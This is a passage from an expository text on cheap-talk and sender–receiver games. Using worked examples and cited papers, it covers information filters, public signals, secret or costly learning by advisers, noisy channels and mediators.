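Now suppose he also gets a weak signal that is right 60% of the time. Alone, it would be worth nothing to him, because it would at most leave him indifferent about adopting policy 1. In the new equilibrium, the lobbyist says "1" in state 0 only four times in nine. When he hears "1", he always adopts policy 1 if his signal agrees, and does so with probability 4/9 if it doesn't. She still gets 3 in state 0. In state 1 his signal matches her message more often, so she gets 3.33, and her average rises to 3.17.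 His payoff also rises, from 1/3 to 8/9, if the right policy is worth 2 to him and the wrong one −3, which fits the 60% rule.

In a second example, the minister has one more option, which gives the lobbyist 0. He prefers it once he is at least 80% sure of state 0. If he has no signal, she can still get 3, but she must never let him become too sure of state 0, so she has to send both messages in both states. She will do that only if she is indifferent between them in each state. Even the faintest signal makes this impossible at a payoff of 3, because sending "1" becomes more profitable in state 1 than in state 0, since his signal is more likely to support it in state 1. If the faint signal is symmetric and has two values, she can still get 2 in equilibrium.

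### News that both players see

Suppose the mayor publishes the original drone survey before the engineer speaks. She still has nothing credible to say, whatever the survey shows, and his loss is again 6/85. If the survey shows 0, for instance, the cost must be 0 or 1/2, and an engineer who finds no damage would claim that it was 1/2. If the survey shows 1/2 and she reports damage, he spends 0.65, which is closer to her ideal of 1/3 than 0 is.

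If he told her the result instead, she might not believe him. Chen (2009) showed in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information* that a receiver who speaks first can't credibly reveal his own information, so he gains little from a two-way conversation. Chen (2012) found in *Value of public information in sender–receiver games* two classes of games in which a more informative public signal doesn't always raise the receiver's payoff, because the sender may say less.

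Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, worked out when such news cannot hurt the receiver. In the model, the sender is fully informed, and the players reach the receiver's best equilibrium both with and without the news. In cheap talk, the news can never hurt the receiver if there are only two states or he has only two actions, but it can if there are more than two of each.

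With two actions, this follows from the result that the receiver either follows the sender or ignores her. A fully informed sender recommends the same action in a given state whatever the news. The receiver therefore compares three plans (follow her, always buy, never buy), and the news doesn't change what any of them gives him in any state. He gets the best of the three, as a person deciding alone would, and the news helps him choose among them.

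This holds only if the sender is fully informed. In the earlier example, the art dealer knows only whether a piece is an original, and she and the collector each get 1/3 when she tells the truth. Suppose a public report reveals whether the piece is a poor fake. If it isn't, the dealer gains the information the filter had kept from her and knows whether the piece is an original or a good fake. The collector then refuses to buy, as he did when she knew everything, and both players get 0.

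Whitmeyer gives an example, with three states and three actions, in which news harms a receiver who faces a fully informed sender. We can think of the receiver as a foundation considering a grant application and the sender as the applicant. The applicant is of low, medium or high quality, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. She gets 1 from a grant of either size and 0 from a refusal, so she has transparent motives, meaning that her preferences over actions don't depend on the state. The foundation's payoffs are as follows.

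| Decision | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small grant | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| No grant | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the foundation's best equilibrium, high applicants ask for a large grant and low applicants ask for a small one. Medium applicants ask for a small grant 11 times in 13. Someone asking for a small grant is then a low applicant with probability 13/24, the highest chance at which the foundation will still agree. Every applicant gets a grant, so none wants to change her request. The foundation's expected payoff is 67/52, or about 1.288.

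Now suppose the foundation first commissions a public report that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. A favourable report lowers the chance that an applicant is low to 1/12 and raises the chance that the applicant is high to 2/3. The same kind of equilibrium then gives the foundation 83/52, or 1.596. After an unfavourable report, the chances of low, medium and high are 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3. Even if every medium applicant asked for a small grant, 5/8 of those asking for one would be low, so the foundation would refuse all such requests. Low applicants would then ask for large grants instead.

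In the best remaining equilibrium, high and medium applicants make different requests, and low applicants are divided between those two requests. The foundation gets 127/132, or 0.962. Its average with the report is 2195/1716, or 1.279, slightly less than without it. With the report, the foundation knows more about which applicants are low, but after an unfavourable report it can no longer learn from applicants which of them are high.

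With only two states this can't happen, because news strong enough to break the old equilibrium leaves the receiver more certain than any of the sender's messages would have.

### News about something else

Public news can affect advice even when it concerns a fact the sender knows nothing about. Jain and Roy study a receiver who can commission a public study of a second, independent fact, such as next year's economy. Suppose the mayor would spend a little more on the road in a boom, and the engineer would spend much more. An economic forecast gives them no information about the damage, but it changes the gap they expect between the amounts they want to spend. After the forecast, they play the standard advice game with that expected gap as the bias.

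A study can't lower the conflict on average, because its forecasts of slumps and booms must average out to what the mayor expected beforehand. It can only make the conflict smaller in some cases and larger in others. Whether this helps him depends on how his loss from imperfect advice changes as the conflict grows.

While the number of intervals stays the same, he loses more on average when the conflict varies than when it is fixed at its mean. With two intervals, for example, his loss is 1/48 plus the square of the conflict. If the conflict is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, he loses 0.0433 when the engineer expects 0.15, and an average of 0.0458 when a study reveals which it is. This extra loss outweighs the benefit of a perfect and free forecast if the economy has only a small effect on his own ideal spending.

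Spreading out the expected conflict helps him near the thresholds at which the engineer loses a message. Just below 1/12, where she has three intervals, a small increase in conflict raises his loss by about 0.44 times the increase. Just above 1/12, where she has two, it raises his loss by only 0.17 times the increase, so his loss curve has a kink at the threshold. Suppose the expected conflict is exactly 1/12, and a study is equally likely to lower or raise it by 0.01. His loss falls by 0.0042 if the expected conflict falls and rises by 0.0018 if it rises, so the study reduces his loss on average. The best study therefore never leaves the expected conflict exactly at a threshold.

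In Jain and Roy's main example, the conflict is 0.0249 in a slump and 0.26 in a boom, and it averages 0.08. The chance of a boom is about 23%, and the mayor would spend 0.074 more in a boom than in a slump. His total loss combines the loss from imperfect advice with the loss from not knowing the state of the economy.

| Study | Expected conflict after each report | Intervals | Loss from advice | Loss from forecast | Total |
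|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0010 | 0.0273 |
| Reveals everything | 0.0249 or 0.26 | 5 or 1 | 0.0259 | 0 | 0.0259 |
| Best | 0.0268 or 0.1458 | 4 or 2 | 0.0237 | 0.0006 | 0.0243 |

If a study reveals everything, the engineer can use five intervals in a slump but can convey nothing in a boom. The best study is vaguer, producing the first report 55% of the time and the second 45%. After the second report, a boom is only about as likely as a slump, so she can still use two intervals. The mayor's forecast is less accurate, but he gains more than three times as much from better advice as he loses from the vaguer forecast.

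If the receiver commissioned no study, the sender would use three intervals. With the best study, she uses sometimes four and sometimes two, but never three, because that mixture gives him a lower average loss than any expected conflict at which she would use three.

Jain and Roy computed the best study for many pairs of conflict levels and all priors between them, keeping the economy as important to the receiver as in the example. A partly revealing study was best in about 38% of cases, but one that skipped a number of intervals was best in only about 4%. Studies with two vague reports, like the one in the example, reduced the loss by up to about 10% compared with the better of revealing everything and revealing nothing. These results assume that the players use the finest equilibrium after each report, and do not hold if the engineer babbles.

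The mayor can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the full forecast to himself and publishing only the vague report. In the main example, this would reduce his total loss to 0.0237. Unlike the drone survey, his private forecast doesn't make the engineer say less. It contains no information about the damage, so he can't use it to correct an exaggerated report from her, and the conflict she expects depends only on what he publishes. But he has to commit to a rule for what he publishes before he sees the forecast.

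If he could also commit to a cap on her spending for each public report, his best choice in this example would be to commission no study, and his loss would fall to 0.0067. When the expected conflict is small, a cap already limits the harm from the conflict, and spreading the conflict out would only raise his average loss.

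## Whether the sender's ignorance can be believed

In nearly all the examples so far, both players knew what the sender could see, and she could not see more. The receiver can sometimes gain by hiding the filter from the sender, as with Ivanov and Sam's two gauges, but he has to know it himself. In practice, he may find it hard to tell how much an adviser knows, and she may be able to learn more without telling him.

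### Learning in secret

In Arieli and colleagues' art sale example, the dealer's advice is useful because she can't tell good fakes from poor ones. Suppose she could learn to do so by taking a course in forgery. Call her a novice before the course and an expert after it. The payoffs depend on which she is and which the collector thinks she is.

| The dealer is | The collector thinks she is | Dealer | Collector |
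|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | A novice | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| An expert | A novice | 2/3 | −4/3 |
| A novice | An expert | 0 | 0 |
| An expert | An expert | 0 | 0 |

A novice can't sell anything if the collector takes her for an expert, so her ignorance helps her only if he knows about it. But if he believes she is a novice, she can double her payoff by taking the course, because she can then sell good fakes as originals. If the course is free and secret, he has to assume she has taken it, so he refuses to buy.

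If the course costs more than 1/3, the most she can gain from it, she stays a novice and he can trust her. If it costs a smaller amount c, sales are possible only if both players randomize. She takes the course with probability 1/5, which makes him break even on pieces she calls original, and he buys such pieces with probability 3c. The course then wins her an extra sale with probability 3c × 1/3 = c, which equals its cost, so she is willing to randomize. Her payoff is c and his is 0, so she gains from a higher course price, up to 1/3, even though she sometimes pays it.

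The engineer with a bias of 0.126 faces the same temptation. Suppose the mayor believes she sees only which third of the scale the state is in, but she secretly measures it exactly. If he keeps trusting her reports, her loss falls from 0.0251 to 0.0146, while his rises from 0.0093 to 0.0198. Once he expects her to do this, the outcome is the same as with an engineer known to be fully informed, which is worse for both than if she saw only the third and reported it honestly.

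An early draft of Lyu and Suen's paper shows that if the receiver can't see which test the sender uses and she can't commit to one, an informative equilibrium exists only if there is also one in which she chooses to be perfectly informed. To see why, suppose that every test is free and take any equilibrium. Because the receiver can't see her test, his response to each message stays the same whatever she learns. Perfect information therefore can't hurt her, just as it can't hurt someone making a decision alone. If it would help her, she would get it, and the equilibrium would break down. If it wouldn't, she could learn the state and then randomize her messages with the same probabilities as before, and the receiver would notice no difference. So an imperfect test is no better than perfect information if she can secretly switch to a perfect test for free.

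### Choosing a test in public

In the main model of Lyu and Suen (2026), the sender starts out knowing only the prior. She publicly commits to a test, sees the result in private and reports it by cheap talk, so she can lie about the result.

Any equilibrium with a fully informed sender has a counterpart in this game. If the informed sender would say "high" in one state and toss a coin in the other, the uninformed sender can choose a test that gives those results with the same probabilities, and then report the result. The converse holds only if the sender could not gain from a more informative test with the receiver's responses held fixed, because knowing the state is equivalent to having the most informative test.

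The extra condition fails in the following example, where the sender is a plant manager and the receiver is a safety regulator. One plant in five is faulty. Each cell lists the manager's payoff first.

| Regulator's decision | Sound plant | Faulty plant |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0, 0 | −4, −6 |
| Order repairs | −1, −1 | −1, −3 |
| Close the plant | −10, −10 | −8, 0 |

The regulator does nothing if the chance of a fault is below 1/4, orders repairs if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and closes the plant if it is above 3/4. A manager who knows that her plant is faulty would like repairs, but if she admits the fault, he closes the plant. She could avoid this if managers of sound plants sometimes reported faults too, but they don't want to pay for repairs they don't need. So a fully informed manager can only babble, and the regulator does nothing. On average, she gets −0.8 and he gets −1.2.

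Now suppose she openly installs an alarm that goes off at every faulty plant and at one sound plant in twelve. Three in 15 plants are faulty, so the alarm goes off at four in 15. The chance of a fault after an alarm is then 3/4, which makes the regulator just willing to order repairs instead of closing the plant. With slightly more false alarms, he would strictly prefer repairs. The manager wants repairs too, because they give her −1, while doing nothing would give her −3 on average. If the alarm doesn't go off, both want him to do nothing. So she reports honestly, and the average payoffs rise to −0.27 for her and −0.67 for him.

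The false alarms protect her from closure, but she would still rather not have them. If she secretly replaced the alarm with a perfect one and he went on ordering repairs, she would pay for repairs only at faulty plants and her payoff would be −0.2. But if he knew about the replacement, he would close every plant where she reported an alarm, so she would stop reporting them. The imperfect alarm therefore helps her only if he can check that she is using it.

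Lyu and Suen use what they call marginal incentives to work out when such a test can exist. With two states, a player's marginal incentive for an action is the player's payoff from that action in the second state minus the payoff in the first. The manager's marginal incentives are −4 for doing nothing, 0 for repairs and 2 for closure. The regulator's are −6, −2 and 10. Both players' marginal incentives rise as the action becomes stricter.

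To report honestly, the manager must prefer the stricter response after an alarm and the milder one otherwise. So the stricter response must become more attractive to her, relative to the milder one, as a fault becomes more likely. This requires her marginal incentive to be higher for the stricter response than for the milder one. If her marginal incentives are in the reverse order of the regulator's, no test can make her reports credible.

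For example, suppose an insurer pays for any accident, and repairs and closure both cost the manager more at a faulty plant. Doing nothing might then give her 0 in both states, while repairs give her −1 at a sound plant and −2 at a faulty one, and closure gives her −10 and −12 respectively. Her marginal incentives are 0, −1 and −2. At a sound plant she still ranks the three decisions as the regulator does, but he can't learn anything from her.

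If both players' marginal incentives have the same order, either of two conditions guarantees that some test helps the sender for some priors. The first is that no action is her worst in both states. The second is that no single action is always at least as good for her as the one the receiver would choose himself. The plant example fails the first condition, because closure is always her worst outcome, but meets the second.

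With two states, we can find the sender's best test by considering only tests with two results, where each result either reveals the state or leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions. The alarm is such a test, because silence proves that the plant is sound and an alarm leaves the regulator indifferent between repairs and closure. It is also the manager's best test. Under mild conditions, when both players want the same decision in one state, as they do here when the plant is sound, the best test has some chance of revealing that state.

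### Paying to learn

Learning usually takes time or money. A sender who has to pay for information may choose to stay ignorant even if nobody is watching.

*Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015) models a sender who secretly chooses how to divide the possible states into groups and learns which group the true state is in. Finer divisions cost more, and she can always choose a coarser one. Pei proves that the sender tells the receiver everything she learns, whatever the two players want. If she were going to send the same message for two groups, she could merge them, send that message for the merged group and save money. The receiver wouldn't notice the change, so he would act as before. She would therefore never pay to tell the two groups apart.

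The proof assumes that the receiver can't see what information the sender chooses to get. If he could, he might respond differently to her messages after she merged two groups, and she could lose more than she saved. The proof also assumes that she doesn't randomize her choice.

A sender who passes on everything she learns may still not learn anything useful. Suppose the art dealer starts with no information and can pay 0.05 to learn either whether a piece is an original or whether it is a poor fake. If the collector trusted her, she would net 1/3 − 0.05 = 0.28 from the first option and 2/3 − 0.05 = 0.62 from the second. She would therefore choose the second and recommend good fakes along with originals. The collector knows this and refuses to buy what she recommends, so she doesn't pay for either option and has no information to withhold.

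Pei also applies the model to advice on a scale, with a cost proportional to how useful the information would be to someone deciding alone. If the engineer divides the scale into intervals, her cost is c(1 − S), where c is a constant and S is the sum of the cubes of the interval lengths. For a given number of intervals, equal ones are the most useful and so cost the most. With two intervals and a bias of b, the border between them is at 1/2 − 2b/(1 − 12c). A bias of 0.05 gives the following results.

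| Cost constant c | Border | Mayor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0233 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0365 |
| 0.15 | 0.625 | 0.0247 |

A small cost makes the advice worse, because the sender saves money by making the intervals less equal. A large cost makes high reports more precise than low ones, reversing the usual pattern. When the border between the intervals is at 0.625, she would still like to move it down to get more spending, but that would make the intervals more equal and cost her more.

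At the highest cost in the table, the engineer pays 0.105 for her information, and her total loss is 0.133, compared with only 0.086 under babbling. She pays because the mayor expects her to know which interval the state is in, and he spends either 0.3125 or 0.8125 depending on what she says. If she learned nothing, she would still have to choose one of these amounts, and she would lose at least 0.140.

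### Open and hidden study

Pei notes that in some earlier models, such as David Austen-Smith's (1994), the sender could only be perfectly informed or completely ignorant. Rossella Argenziano, Sergei Severinov and Francesco Squintani (2016) let her choose how much evidence to gather, and compared the outcomes when the receiver can see her choice and when he can't. In the road example, the engineer drills holes at random spots, and each hole reveals damage with a probability equal to the state.

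If the engineer finds damage in k of n holes, her posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so neighbouring means are 1/(n + 2) apart. She reports honestly if this gap is at least twice her bias. With a bias of 0.05, she can drill up to eight holes and still report honestly. The mayor's loss is then 1/(6(n + 2)), or 0.0167 with eight holes.

Suppose each hole she drills adds 0.005 to her loss. If she sets the spending herself, she stops after four holes, because the information from a fifth would reduce her loss by only 0.004. If she advises the mayor and he can count the holes, he can get her to drill eight by threatening to ignore her advice if she drills fewer. The threat is credible because babbling is always an equilibrium. Drilling eight holes leaves her with a total loss of 0.059, compared with 0.086 if she drills none and he ignores her. His loss is 0.0167, compared with 0.0303 if she sets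 the spending.

If the mayor can't count the holes, he can't get her to drill eight. She could secretly drill four, send whichever of the reports he expects suits her best, and reduce her total loss to 0.0485. But an adviser can still have more reason to study than someone with the authority to decide. Suppose a hole costs 0.03 and the mayor expects her to drill one. He will spend 1/3 or 2/3, depending on what she says. If she skips the hole, she has to choose between these amounts, although she would like him to spend 0.55. Drilling therefore reduces her loss by 0.039, which is more than the hole costs, so she does it. If she set the budget herself, she could spend 0.55 without drilling. The hole would then be worth only 0.028 to her, which is less than it costs, so she wouldn't drill it.

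Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, explain that Argenziano and colleagues found this advantage of communication over delegation whether or not the receiver can see how much the sender studies. If he can, he can ignore a sender who studies too little. If he can't, the sender has to choose among responses that suit someone who has studied as much as he expects.

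In Deimen and Szalay's model, the sender and the receiver have different but correlated ideal actions. At first neither knows either ideal, and both are content to change nothing. The sender can study both ideals for free and choose how precisely she learns each one. The receiver sees these choices but not the results.

For example, suppose a consultant advises the head of a firm on a price change. The consultant's ideal change and the head's each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 1/2. If the consultant learns only her own ideal, the best guess of the head's is half of hers. He would therefore halve any figure she gave him, so she would exaggerate. If she learns only his ideal, the best guess of her own is half of his, so she would understate his.

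She can make the two tendencies cancel by learning his ideal exactly and her own imprecisely. If the error in her signal about her own ideal has a variance of 1.5, her best guess of her ideal is also, once he hears it, his best guess of his own. She reports it honestly, he follows it, and each has an expected loss of 1/2. If he let her decide, she would learn her own ideal exactly and lose nothing, but his expected loss would be 1, the same as with no change.

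Deimen and Szalay show that an expert who only gives advice chooses to stay partly ignorant of her own ideal if biased advice would be ineffective enough, which is the case when extreme disagreement is likely. She also needs the receiver to see what she studies. Otherwise, she would learn her own ideal exactly while he was still following her advice, and he would soon discount it again. An in-house consultant can avoid this problem because the firm can easily monitor which files she asks for.

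### When the receiver doesn't know whether she knows

Sometimes the receiver can't tell whether the sender knows anything. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is, is a greater enemy of truth than a liar. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, test this claim in the standard model of advice on a scale. With some probability, the sender is ignorant of the state and wants the action to be as high or as low as possible. Otherwise she is fully informed and has the usual bias. The receiver knows this probability and whether an ignorant sender would want a high or low action, but not which kind of sender he faces.

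Suppose an engineer who has inspected the road has a bias of 0.2, and there is a 10% chance that the mayor's adviser never inspected it. The results below follow from the paper's model and are for equilibria with two reports, "low" and "high". The border is the state at which an informed engineer switches from one report to the other.

| Possible ignorant adviser | Border | Spending after "low" | Spending after "high" | Mayor's loss |
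|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.0608 |
| Wants low spending | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.614 | 0.0539 |
| Wants high spending | 0.095 | 0.047 | 0.542 | 0.0642 |

If ignorant advisers want low spending, they always say "low". The mayor therefore trusts that report less and spends more after hearing it. This makes "low" more attractive to an informed engineer who has found moderate damage, and she now uses it for states up to 0.227 instead of 0.1. The two intervals become closer in length, so he learns more from her reports. In this example, that gain outweighs his loss from the cases in which his adviser knows nothing. An informed engineer's expected loss also falls, from 0.101 to 0.072. If ignorant advisers instead want high spending, they always say "high". An informed engineer's intervals then become slightly less equal in length, and both she and the mayor are worse off.

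At this bias, the doubt helps the mayor if the chance of ignorance is below about 28%. But with a bias of 0.126, a 10% chance of an ignorant adviser who wants low spending raises the mayor's loss from 0.0367 to 0.0418. An engineer with that bias already gives fairly useful reports, so the mayor has less to gain from improving them.

Unlike the art dealer, these ignorant advisers have no reason to learn in secret, because they want the same thing in every state and would send the same message even if they knew the truth. Srivastava and colleagues show that an informed sender with a very large bias, by contrast, may still say "low" when the state is low enough. They also consider a receiver who doesn't know which way an ignorant sender leans. He can still gain from the doubt if both directions are equally likely and the chance of ignorance is small.

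## Garbling what the sender says instead of what she knows

A filter fails if the sender can secretly learn what it hides. When the receiver can't prevent this, the players may still be able to garble her messages on their way to him. She then knows the state exactly, but chance affects what he hears. This can make both players better off, though it works in different games than a filter does.

### A pigeon that may not arrive

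*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to Roger Myerson, who in 1991 described a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. Suppose demand at a remote trading post is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the manager knows which. The owner can expand the post, keep it as it is, or close it. Each cell lists the manager's payoff first.

| Owner's decision | Strong demand | Weak demand |
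|---|---|---|
| Expand | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Keep | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Close | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

If her messages always arrive, he can't learn anything from them. If he believed her, he would close the post when she reported weak demand, and she would get 0. She would get 1 by claiming strong demand, so she would claim it even when demand was weak. Vague or randomized reports don't work either. He therefore keeps the post as it is, and on average she gets 1 and he gets 2.

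Now suppose she can reach him only by pigeon, and hawks catch half of all pigeons. She sends one if demand is strong and none if it is weak. If a pigeon arrives, he expands. If none arrives, there is still a one in three chance that demand is strong, just high enough for him to keep the post open. She has no reason to send a pigeon when demand is weak, because the risk of expansion would lower her average payoff from 2 to 1.5. The average payoffs across both levels of demand rise to 1.5 for her and 2.25 for him. Without the hawks, he would know that demand was weak whenever no pigeon arrived, and he would close the post.

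A filter works equally well here. If the manager noticed strong demand only half the time and otherwise learned nothing, she would be willing to report honestly, and both players would get the same payoffs as with the pigeon. No filter gives the owner more than 2.25.

A mediator can give him more. A mediator is a neutral go-between who hears the sender's report, can't check it, and makes a recommendation that the receiver is free to ignore. Suppose the mediator follows this rule:

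- If the manager reports strong demand, recommend "expand" with probability 2/3 and "keep" with probability 1/3.
- If she reports weak demand, recommend "keep" with probability 2/3 and "close" with probability 1/3.

She gets 4/3 in either state by telling the truth and can't gain by lying. The owner is willing to follow every recommendation, and his average payoff rises to 2.5.

He gains because the post now closes in a third of the cases where demand is weak. A filter can't achieve this. Whatever the manager believes about demand, she would rather keep the post than close it, so she would never pass on a signal that led to closure. With a mediator, she has to report before chance determines whether the post stays open or closes.

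### Lost letters

In Blume and colleagues' model of advice on a scale, the receiver sometimes gets a random message instead of the sender's, and he can't tell when. They point out that losing messages can have the same effect.

Suppose the town engineer has a bias of 0.1. If her letters always arrive, she can use two intervals, which meet at 0.3, and the mayor's loss is 0.0308. If the post loses one letter in 126, there is an equilibrium with three intervals.

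| Damage | What the engineer sends | What the mayor spends if nothing gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Nothing | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | "Some damage" | 0.18 |
| Above 0.32 | "Serious damage" | 0.66 |

When the mayor gets no letter, there is a 16% chance that one got lost. The damage averages 0.52 when the engineer writes and 0.02 when she doesn't, so he spends 0.84 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.52 = 0.10. This is exactly what an engineer who finds no damage wants. If letters never got lost, he would spend only 0.02 when he heard nothing, and she would prefer to write whenever she found any damage.

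The mayor's loss falls to 0.0300, and hers falls by the same amount. Blume and colleagues split the change into three parts. The finer intervals alone would reduce his loss to 0.0280. Losing some letters would raise it to 0.0285, even if he always knew when one was missing. Because he doesn't know, it rises again to 0.0300.

Losing one letter in 126 is the best rate at this bias. A small enough amount of noise helps at every bias below 1/2 except 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, where noise can't improve on the best equilibrium without it. At biases from 1/4 to 1/2, where the engineer could otherwise convey nothing, any amount helps. Noise can also help when losses are proportional to the error, so the players needn't dislike risk for it to be useful.

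### The best mediator

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out how much any mediator could achieve in the uniform model. With any mediator, the mayor's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, where b is the engineer's bias, and the best amount of noise achieves exactly this. At a bias of 0.1, the minimum loss is 0.03.

The limit follows from the players' incentives. Let L(x) be the engineer's expected loss in state x, and let y(x) be the mayor's average spending in that state.

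1. The engineer must not gain by reporting a slightly different state. Her loss L(x) therefore changes with x only because her ideal changes, and it rises at the rate 2(x + b − y(x)).
2. The mayor follows a recommendation only if it equals the average state in which he hears it. His spending therefore averages 1/2. If C is the average of x times y(x), his expected loss R is 1/3 − C. Her average loss is R + b², as in ordinary cheap talk.
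3. Adding up the changes in step 1 over the whole scale shows that her average loss is also L(0) + b − 2/3 + 2C.
4. Setting the two expressions for her loss equal, and replacing C with 1/3 − R, gives

R = (b(1 − b) + L(0))/3

So the mediator's rule affects the mayor's loss only through L(0), the engineer's loss when she finds no damage. The best rules make L(0) zero by giving her exactly what she wants in that state, as the lost letters do.

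The formula also shows why a mediator is almost useless at a bias of 0.126. In the best equilibrium of direct talk, an engineer who finds no damage wants the mayor to spend 0.126, and he spends 0.124, so a mediator has almost nothing left to improve. The best mediator reduces the mayor's loss from 0.036709 to 0.036708, and a noisy channel that loses about one message in 1,100 could do the same. The four-signal filter reduces the loss to 0.0055.

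A filter can bring the mayor's loss below the mediator's limit because step 1 applies only to a sender who knows the exact state. An engineer who sees only a few possible signals has far fewer ways to misreport, so keeping her honest restricts the mayor's actions less. In the uniform model, a filter with equal cells beats the best mediator at every bias up to 1/4. Above 1/4, the best mediator does better, as this comparison of the mayor's losses shows.

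| Bias | Direct talk | Best mediator | Filter with equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0033 |
| 0.126 | 0.0367 | 0.0367 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0208 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0833 |

The gap between direct talk and the best mediator rises and falls as the bias grows. Jain and Roy show that it is (2j²b − 1)²/(12j²) when the engineer uses j intervals, so it is zero at a bias of 1/(2j²). The bias of 0.126 is very close to 1/8, where the gap is zero for j = 2.

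At a bias of 0.3, losing some of the engineer's letters can make her advice informative, even though no filter can. Suppose the post loses 13.5% of letters and the engineer writes only if the damage is above 0.133. The mayor spends 0.567 if he gets a letter and 0.3 if he doesn't. Under a filter, an honest report leaves both players with the same estimate of the damage, so she always wants him to spend 0.3 more than he does. When letters can get lost, she knows more than he does. The damage averages only 0.067 when she chooses not to write, so she wants him to spend 0.367 on average, and he spends 0.3 because a letter may have been lost. The gap is smaller than under a filter, so she is willing to stay silent when the damage is slight.

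A conversation can sometimes replace the mediator. In a construction by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, the players create the randomness themselves. The construction works as follows when the bias is 0.1.

1. The engineer says whether the damage is above 0.2. At the same moment, each player names a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether the conversation may continue. Neither player can influence the odds alone.
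2. If the damage is below 0.2, the mayor spends 0.1.
3. If it is above 0.2, the conversation ends with probability 4/9 and he spends 0.6. Otherwise she says whether the damage is above 0.4, and he spends 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't.

An engineer who finds damage just below 0.2 would like him to spend about 0.3. She could get this by claiming slightly more damage, but only if the conversation continued. The risk that he would spend 0.6 is just enough to deter her from exaggerating. His loss is 0.03, the same as with the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues proved that two rounds of talk can match the best mediator at any bias up to 1/8. Between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a limited number of rounds can match it.

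Randomness helps only because the mayor is free to ignore what he hears. Goltsman and colleagues also considered an arbitrator whose decisions bind both players, and found that the best arbitrator never randomizes and instead caps the engineer's spending, as described earlier.

### What a mediator can't check

With two actions, a mediator helps neither player. In the original art example, for instance, a filter that shows the dealer only whether a piece is an original gives each player 1/3. A mediator could try to copy the filter by recommending a purchase only when the dealer reports an original, but a dealer who knows everything will also report an original when she has a good fake. No other rule fixes this, because whenever she wants a sale, she chooses the report most likely to produce one. The mediator therefore treats originals and good fakes alike, and the collector refuses to buy,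 as he does without a mediator.

Arieli and colleagues prove that the same holds for every game with two actions and a fully informed sender. Under any mediator, the receiver takes a given action with the same probability in every state where the sender wants it. In the states where she doesn't, he also takes it with a single probability, which is no higher than the first. If he gains anything by listening, both players do best when these probabilities are 1 and 0. The sender can achieve this by telling him directly which action she prefers.

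A mediator may still be useful to an outsider. In one of their examples, the outsider gains only if the receiver takes action 1 in state 0, a mistake that hurts both players. The mediator recommends action 1 whenever the sender reports state 1, and half the time when she reports state 0. The receiver is barely willing to follow the recommendation. The sender reports honestly because lying in state 0 would make the mistake certain. When the two players talk directly, the mistake never happens, because in state 0 the sender can always choose the message least likely to cause it.

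With three actions, a mediator can make both players better off than they would be if they talked directly for as long as they liked. Arieli and colleagues show this with three equally likely states and three actions, both numbered 0, 1 and 2 and arranged in a circle. The sender gets 1 if the action matches the state, and the receiver gets 1 if the action is the next number round the circle. Without communication, each gets 1/3. A mediator who recommends one of their two preferred actions at random gives each of them 1/2.

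Direct talk always gives the sender and the receiver less than 1/2 each. To reach 1/2, the conversation would have to end with the receiver ruling out one state and considering the other two equally likely. But the sender could then get 2/3 by pretending at first to be in a state chosen at random, waiting until she was about to rule out a state, and then deciding whether to continue. She can't do this with a mediator, because she reports only once and can't react to what comes next.

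A filter would also work if it showed the sender the mediator's random recommendation instead of the state. She would be willing to pass it on, and each player would again get 1/2. With three or more senders, the senders and receiver can reproduce anything a mediator does by talking among themselves, according to results that Arieli and colleagues cite.

In other games a mediator helps the sender even though no filter can. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) describes a seller on an online platform with three potential buyers, two general users and one specialist. Her product suits either the general users or the specialist. She knows which, but only wants to sell as many as possible. A buyer gets 1 from a product that suits him and 0 from one that doesn't, and the price is 1/3, so he buys if he thinks the chance that it suits him is at least 1/3.

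Suppose the chance that the product suits the specialist is 1/6. If the buyers hear nothing, only the two general users buy. When the sender talks to the buyers directly, every message she uses must lead to the same expected number of sales, which can be at most 2. This is true however much she knows, so filtering what she learns can't help her. The platform, however, can commit to a rule that picks a public message at random based on her report.

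| Seller's report | "For general users" (2 sales) | "Could be either" (3 sales) | "For specialists" (1 sale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits general users | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Suits the specialist | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

After the message "could be either", the chance that the product suits the specialist is exactly 1/3, so all three buy. The seller expects 2.25 sales whichever report she makes, so she is willing to tell the truth. Without the message that produces only one sale, she would always say that the product suited the specialist, to improve her chance of selling to everyone.

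If the platform could check the product itself, the sender could expect 2.5 sales, her Bayesian persuasion payoff. Corrao and Dai prove that when the sender has transparent motives, a mediator who can't check her reports gives her the full persuasion payoff only if direct talk already does. Otherwise, she loses some of that payoff because she has to be kept honest. In other games, a filter can avoid this loss. The art dealer, for example, gets the full persuasion payoff of 2/5 even though nobody can check what she says.

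### Tests whose design the sender doesn't know

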